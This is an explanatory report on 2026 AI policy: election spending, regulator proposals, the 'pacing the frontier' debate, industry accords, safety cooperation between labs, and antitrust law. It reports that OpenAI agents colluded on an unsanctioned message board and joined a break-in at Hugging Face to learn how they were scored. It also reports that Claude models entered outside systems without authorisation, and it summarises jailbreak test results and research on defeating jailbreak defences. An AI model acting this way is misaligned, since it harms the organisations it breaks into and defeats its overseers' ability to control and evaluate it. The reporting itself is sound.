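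Companies and their executives also spent money to influence who would be elected to the next Congress, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026).

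The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had opposed SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Other large donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. Anthropic still has political influence under this condition, since a non-profit can run campaigns about policy.

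The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from official records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two together, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries.

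Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. It may have hoped to discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Axios that he began donating to candidates who took AI risk seriously because of this possibility. AI safety groups and individuals spent $48 million on the elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

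After the Bores race, both networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

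Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. But Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and Republicans without any AI money lost too, so it is hard to say that one side's money worked better. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but larger shares named the cost of living, corruption or the war with Iran. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side crypto and AI committees supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. But crypto committees spent about $170 million of the $250 million, so these results can't show how voters reacted to AI money.

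OpenAI was also divided internally. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI employees had revolted against it, according to Curi. At least one OpenAI researcher donated to the safety side. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. A company's lobbying position therefore only roughly indicates what its employees want, or even what its top executives will fund.

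### Lobbying and the next Congress

Direct lobbying costs much less than elections. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026). Anthropic's spending had roughly tripled in a year, while OpenAI's had doubled. Together they spent less in those six months than Leading the Future spent trying to defeat Bores. Meta spent far more, about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that total covers every issue it lobbied on.

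These totals don't show which provisions a company asked for. The Financial Times concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying both to prevent excessive regulation and to influence the rules. Those aims can lead two rivals to lobby for the same bill, or against each other over details that decide which of them must spend more to comply.

The elections may have made federal safety legislation easier to pass. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided many votes but thinks strong AI laws are now much more likely. The morning after the election, he wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future has pointed out, and Trump can veto what passes.

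With 56 seats, a united Democratic party would still need four Republican votes. An AI company that opposed a bill could block it by persuading a handful of senators, which is far easier than changing a 99-to-1 vote. A company that supported the bill could have just as much influence, especially if it convinced Republicans that the rules would not hold back American AI. Disagreements among the companies could therefore affect the next federal bill more than they affected earlier ones.

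## How far did the rival leaders agree in 2026?

By mid-September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all publicly said that AI development should slow down. They broadly agreed that outsiders should test the most capable models and that companies should follow common standards. They had not settled who would enforce the standards, whether a government could block a release, or how much slower development should be. Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown, and the agreements companies signed that autumn committed them to less than Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had proposed in the summer.

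### Three proposals for a regulator

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman published their plans within five weeks of one another in June and July. Each borrowed from an existing institution, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out:

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, an industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites |
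| Who would run it | The US government | The industry, under federal oversight | An international forum led by the US |
| How it would make companies comply | Compulsory tests and a power to block releases from the start | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps compulsory for market access later | Certification, with access to frontier models and markets as leverage |

Amodei's plan was the strictest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 because stricter rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. He now wanted a qualified outside party to test every model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three dangers grow faster. The government could stop a release only over those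 four dangers. Amodei, whose company the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk a few months earlier, also asked for protection against political favouritism.

Hassabis published his plan on July 14. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would voluntarily share a new model with the standards body up to 30 days before release, and that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

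The plans differ most when a model fails its tests. Suppose testers discover a week before launch that a new model can plan an attack on a power grid. Under Amodei's plan, the government could stop the launch. In the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan, the company could launch anyway and accept the criticism. Under Altman's plan, the result would depend on whether enough countries and companies were willing to shut the offender out.

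Even so, the rivals were unusually polite about each other's ideas. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's plan, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". In April Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and over the summer the Trump administration had intervened twice to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These events gave the rivals a common reason to want rules, since a company that expects the government to intervene anyway may prefer a regulator with published tests to ad hoc demands from officials.

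### Open weights and the staff letter

Within two weeks of Hassabis's proposal, the companies had divided along different lines over open-weight models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model of roughly frontier ability. On July 24 Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open weights in the United States. He argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools.

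Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei answered that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the US, and that criminals could use open ones for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Willison quotes him as also wanting a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But his June plan would let the government block or reverse a release. Compulsory testing would therefore burden open-weight developers more, because they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

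On July 28, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means AI systems doing the research that produces the next AI systems, which many people in the field call recursive self-improvement. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

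Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help building the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, not a call to slow down now. That made it easier to sign, since someone who thought a slowdown premature could still want a way to slow down later. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools and make the decision. On the same day, Zuckerberg published an essay with the opposite emphasis, arguing that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future in which a few companies and governments controlled AI.

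Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general belief among AI's leaders that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused some of its training, so that belief was overstated, at least for short pauses.

### Amodei's September essay

The break-in at Hugging Face in July did a lot to shift the discussion from regulators to speed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scoring them. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations'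 systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that proposals to pause AI had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make models' aims match their makers' intentions, could greatly reduce the danger.

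Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents, though they caused little damage, had shown what a more capable group with the same disposition might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the break-in is much better evidence of how the agents behaved than of how quickly later ones will become dangerous.

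His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some of this would need government support because of competition law.
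3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second more believable, since outside evaluators could help rivals trust one another to keep to a slower pace, as Fudenberg and Koh also suggested. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. Banking offers a precedent, as supervisors already work alongside a bank's staff.

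Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean stopping. He had also changed his mind in three months. In June he had written that AI might eventually need stricter controls than aircraft, but that policymakers should not act too soon.

### How the others replied

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Days before the essay, OpenAI had called for compulsory national safety requirements and said it would support slower capability growth if that was necessary for safety. Altman agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he did not think companies had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

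Musk reposted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right," but he preferred a quite different method. In an interview that summer, he had suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release, because they have technical knowledge that officials lack and "an incentive to keep the others honest". This would use rivalry as a safety check, though a competitor would also have an incentive to exaggerate a problem to delay a rival's launch.

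Hassabis said that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Nadella liked the idea of embedded evaluators and welcomed deliberate pacing, but objected to a few companies leading the effort. He wanted other countries, academics and the wider industry to have a say. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim but criticised Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person, which he thought made AI more dangerous (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

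Nobody in this exchange put a number on the slowdown, which leaves sceptics little to check. A company that delays each model by a week and one that halves its research budget could both say they are pacing the frontier. One sceptic, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms, had already doubted Anthropic's sincerity when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

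### Zuckerberg's and Huang's objections

Zuckerberg argued that each company should make its own technology safe. He said companies already have a reason to do so because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. In his view, any laboratory can also slow its own training when it needs to, so companies can handle the problem without a collective slowdown.

Huang thought the market would do the same job. He said a company should wait to release a product until it is confident that customers will appreciate it, and that "we don't need any new laws" for that. He did not think safety and innovation conflicted. He also objected to the warnings, calling talk of AI destroying humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Both men had argued in July that concentrated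 control was itself a danger, and a body through which a few large companies set everyone's pace would be an example of such control.

OpenAI's pauses support part of Zuckerberg's case, because OpenAI slowed down on its own when its models misbehaved. But it did so after the Hugging Face break-in, which the prospect of liability had not prevented. Liability also works badly when the harm is too large for the company to pay for. Huang's argument has a similar gap. Customers can punish a company for a bad product, but Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's evaluation, and most victims of a serious accident would not be customers either.

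The two men's business interests fit their views. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle or unsold, and compulsory testing would make it harder for Meta to release open weights. But the supporters of regulation have interests too, so this is no reason to dismiss the two men's arguments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

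### Would Chinese developers slow down?

An agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit their models to an American body. China had already asked for a global organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States. The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China.

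The objection is strongest against a speed limit. Suppose American companies are six months ahead. If they slow down and Chinese developers don't, Chinese models will still reach any given level of ability as soon as they would have otherwise. American restraint can then delay that level by six months at most, after which the most capable models will be Chinese. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which is more than a six-month lead would allow.

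The limit would be looser if Chinese companies depend on American ones. A developer that learns by distilling American models has less to copy when those models improve more slowly, and export controls on chips could hold it back further. Amodei therefore combines a slowdown at home with tighter controls on chips and distillation. The combination is awkward because the US government would be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to restrict its AI industry.

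Amodei ranked the possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, though he argued that either side would give up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with enough to deter an attack.

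So far the two governments have done something more modest than any of these. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The China objection is much weaker against outside testing and embedded evaluators. A 30-day review uses up only a small part of a six-month lead, and a company can let METR into its offices without slowing its research much. People who cite China against "regulation" in general are often using an argument against limits on the pace of development to oppose inspections.

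### From a White House plan to a private authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They wanted the government involved, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the draft stalled.

Accounts differ slightly on why the plan stopped. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) relays a report by The Information that it stopped because Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it publicly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the same reporting as saying that the plan failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true if the two men's opposition caused the plan to lose support there. But Trump was calling warnings about AI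 "hoaxes" in the same month, and his administration had long resisted a strong regulator, so Zuckerberg and Huang may have mainly given reluctant officials a good reason to stop.

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. This is the clearest case in 2026 of disagreement among AI leaders holding back safety policy. They disagreed about whether the industry needed common rules, but Altman did not disagree with Musk or Amodei on this.

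By September 24 the three companies were planning a private body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. According to 李, the candidates to lead it include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump. The working group had not yet approached all the candidates.

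Several basic questions were still open. The group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that already tests some. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most open-weight developers, though these developers could be included later if they produced a sufficiently capable model. As of September 28, the founders had not set out any enforcement powers. They hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, slightly later than Hassabis had wanted.

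FINRA can fine stockbrokers or expel them from the industry because US law gives it that power. Without the government, the new authority could write standards but would lack the enforcement power in Hassabis's model.

### What the companies signed

On September 29 Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new official term for AI. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Brockman signed for OpenAI, while Altman was speaking at the company's developer conference. The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

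1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and must prevent the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

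The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might make sense one day. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the accord because it follows their view of who is responsible for safety. It begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier. Amodei got outside scrutiny, but in a weaker form than he had proposed. An auditor that reports to a committee of the company's own board is less independent than an embedded evaluator who reports incidents to outsiders. Still, six companies, including Google and Meta, voluntarily promised outside audits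 a year after California's legislators had removed them from SB 53.

The signatories interpreted the same page differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the matter as largely finished, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A second agreement followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

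| | Outside testing | Limits on danger or speed | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Common standards for tests before release | None announced | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| White House accord | An outside auditor checks each company's controls | None | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia |
| Paris Call | "Where appropriate" | No common limits | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |

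Google's absence from Paris is a little surprising, since Hassabis had spent the summer campaigning for common tests and Google had signed the accord in Washington, but the head of a laboratory does not always decide what its parent company signs.

### Which promises have companies kept?

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who watch the work every day. Anthropic has made the most visible progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with them. OpenAI has since paused training and tightened its internal controls, which are real changes but do not give outsiders that daily view.

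The accord is harder to assess because a company can appoint an auditor and a board committee without publishing their findings. Outsiders may therefore not learn whether the controls work until another model escapes them. The government's testing is not very transparent either. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing new models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

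In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for more than any company has signed. His outline for a law includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. OpenAI published its own call for legal limits on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI are now closer to each other on how fast AI should advance than either is to Meta or Nvidia.

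### Why the rivals could agree

Personal hostility did not prevent rival leaders from supporting the same proposals in 2026. Even Altman and Musk, who had fought each other in court, both praised Hassabis's plan in July and supported Amodei's in September. Altman also promised to copy Anthropic's policy six months after Amodei accused him of lying about the Pentagon deal.

Events seem to have changed the leaders' positions more than diplomacy did. The proposals for a regulator followed the alarm over Mythos, and the calls to slow down followed the Hugging Face break-in and the rapid progress of the summer. Amodei's position hardened between June and September, although his company was still selling the same kind of product to the same customers. Zuckerberg and Huang knew about the same incidents but did not change their minds. They started from a different view of where the danger lies and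 would have lost more from the proposed remedy.

Personal distrust may matter more once agreement requires the leaders to work together. Musk risks little by writing that Amodei is right, but a joint standards body would require the companies to share information and accept each other's judgement. The plans for the Standards Authority list Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, but not xAI. Musk may have declined to join, or the others may not have asked him.

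## Do the companies work together on safety, and does competition law stop them?

Frontier companies share some information about threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. The companies have not signed an agreement to delay a model together, partly because of US competition law. Courts are very suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back a product. But the law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone or letting inspectors in, and some leaders don't want a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to the law.

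### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter made the most ambitious promise of cooperation. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

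OpenAI itself would have made the forecast that triggered the promise, and judged whether the rival's values were good enough. If OpenAI gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gave itself 65%, Anthropic would have a better-than-even chance but would not clearly be ahead, so OpenAI could reasonably keep competing. The promise works best when one careful project has a long lead, but the leading companies have often been only months apart.

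OpenAI is not known to have applied the clause. Its board discussed a merger with Anthropic in 2023 after firing Altman, but the directors did not claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project now seems to have lapsed. Euronews (2026) reported that the company's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, does not mention it. In the statement, OpenAI acknowledges that it has become a much larger force in the world. By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying that its five principles guide how it builds AI and engages in public policy.

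Keeping the promise might also have been illegal, because an agreement between two rivals that one will stop competing is almost exactly what antitrust law exists to prevent. OpenAI could perhaps have merged with the other project instead, but regulators can block mergers too.

### What the companies have done together

The main permanent channel between the companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the agreement works, so outsiders can't tell whether members report a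 serious incident within hours or only summarise it months later. Musk's company is not a member, and neither is any startup, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the outer filters that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their findings in August.

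Neither company's models were better at everything. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but it was easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) than OpenAI's reasoning models. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic had expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

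These findings were useful because each company had tests the other lacked and little reason to go easy on the other's models. But the exercise was fairly safe for both companies. The models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. The companies revealed how their models behaved with fewer filters and something about how they test for danger, but they did not have to hand over model weights, training methods or unreleased models.

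The exercise also went ahead during a commercial dispute. That August, Anthropic said OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. It said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

Joint research papers require even less disclosure. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from July 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's written reasoning, because it can show that the model intends to misbehave. They warned that some kinds of training could make the reasoning less informative. That October, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from the same three companies and several universities attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers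 shared ideas and methods of attack without their employers having to reveal launch plans or how they trained their best models. Joint papers can influence what the companies do next, but they aren't binding.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried to repeat their mutual testing in 2026 but dropped the deal while drawing up contracts, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan blames a "structural trap" in voluntary safety agreements. Whatever the exact cause, the two companies had managed a similar exercise a year earlier under the same antitrust statutes.

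On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Later that month, the three companies were planning their Standards Authority.

### How US law treats agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This rule gives grounds for a challenge if OpenAI and Google promise each other to delay a model, but not if OpenAI decides on its own to delay one it thinks is dangerous.

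Some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are usually illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", using the facts of each case to weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that engineers who cut their fees would design dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. This is a problem for AI companies because the usual case for a joint slowdown is that competition makes them less careful.

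The legal risk therefore depends on what exactly the companies agree to do. Suppose three companies discover that their AI agents can all escape from the same kind of sandbox:

| What the companies do | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another how the escape worked | Each can still sell whatever it likes | Low, unless they also exchange prices or launch plans |
| Adopt the same test for escapes | Customers can compare models, but a badly designed test could favour the companies that wrote it | Moderate |
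| Agree that nobody will release a new model for six months | Customers wait longer for better products | High |

Cooperation on safety can become legally riskier without the companies quite noticing. A shared safety test is fairly easy to defend if each company decides for itself what to do about a bad score, since customers benefit from knowing which models are safe. If the companies also promise not to release any model that fails, they have made an agreement about releases. Just Security warns that courts might treat a coordinated delay as a limit on output and therefore as illegal per se.

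Private lawsuits make companies' lawyers especially cautious, because a plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the loss. For example, if 50 million people paid for AI subscriptions and an illegal slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less, the loss after a year would be $600 million, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. The subscribers say the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation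 or an exemption.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The evidence for an agreement looks thin. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably to Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, but none of them named a speed, a date or a penalty for not complying. Courts generally want more than rivals saying similar things in public. Even so, the case could make executives more careful about what they say.

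### The Banks and Schiff bill

Two months before the lawsuit, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create an exemption. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but its text would allow much more.

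The bill lists six kinds of risk. Four are theft or distillation of American models by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. The other two are AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these dangers much more likely, and models vulnerable to unauthorised access.

For these risks alone, companies could cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. They could exchange information and help one another, including with staff and hardware. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if they first told the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and the restriction's scope.

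The exemption has several limits:

- Reducing the risk must be the "exclusive purpose" of the cooperation, with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving any other aim.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they qualify and acted in good faith.
- A company that receives information must have controls that limit its use for other purposes.
- The part on sharing information does not allow price-fixing, dividing up a market or boycotts.
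- The attorney general can ask a court to stop the cooperation if it would probably increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

A joint limit on AI systems that improve themselves, which Amodei wants, could qualify if the companies tied it to one of the listed dangers, but a general slowdown to give workers time to adjust to AI probably could not. The "exclusive purpose" rule could also create legal risk for companies that sincerely want to improve safety. OpenAI was short of computing power when Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September. If such a pause had also freed chips for paying customers, a plaintiff could have argued that safety was not its only purpose.

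Other parts of the bill are looser. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a product, but would not have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice confidential. Customers might therefore never learn that the delay was agreed, which would make it hard to challenge an agreement that was really about profit.

The bill has support from both parties but had not become law by the November elections. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version in its bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026) reported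 in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. By mid-September, the defence bill included the Banks and Schiff text, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal. The same article said that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

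### Do companies need an exemption?

The best argument for one is that companies' uncertainty about the law can delay urgent conversations about safety. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may want to call a counterpart at a rival that afternoon. An article in Just Security, written by people who advised the bill's sponsors on it, argues that the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to allow such calls freely. A lawyer can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, for an opinion on a plan, but the answer often takes months. In late 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, without replacing them.

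Congress has solved a similar problem before. In 2014 the same agencies found that companies were reluctant to warn one another about cyberattacks, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent such warnings. Some companies still hesitated, so in 2015 Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into a cybersecurity law. According to Just Security, the law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain. This is a good precedent for sharing information about threats but a weaker one for joint delays, because delays give customers less to buy and warning a rival about a hacker does not.

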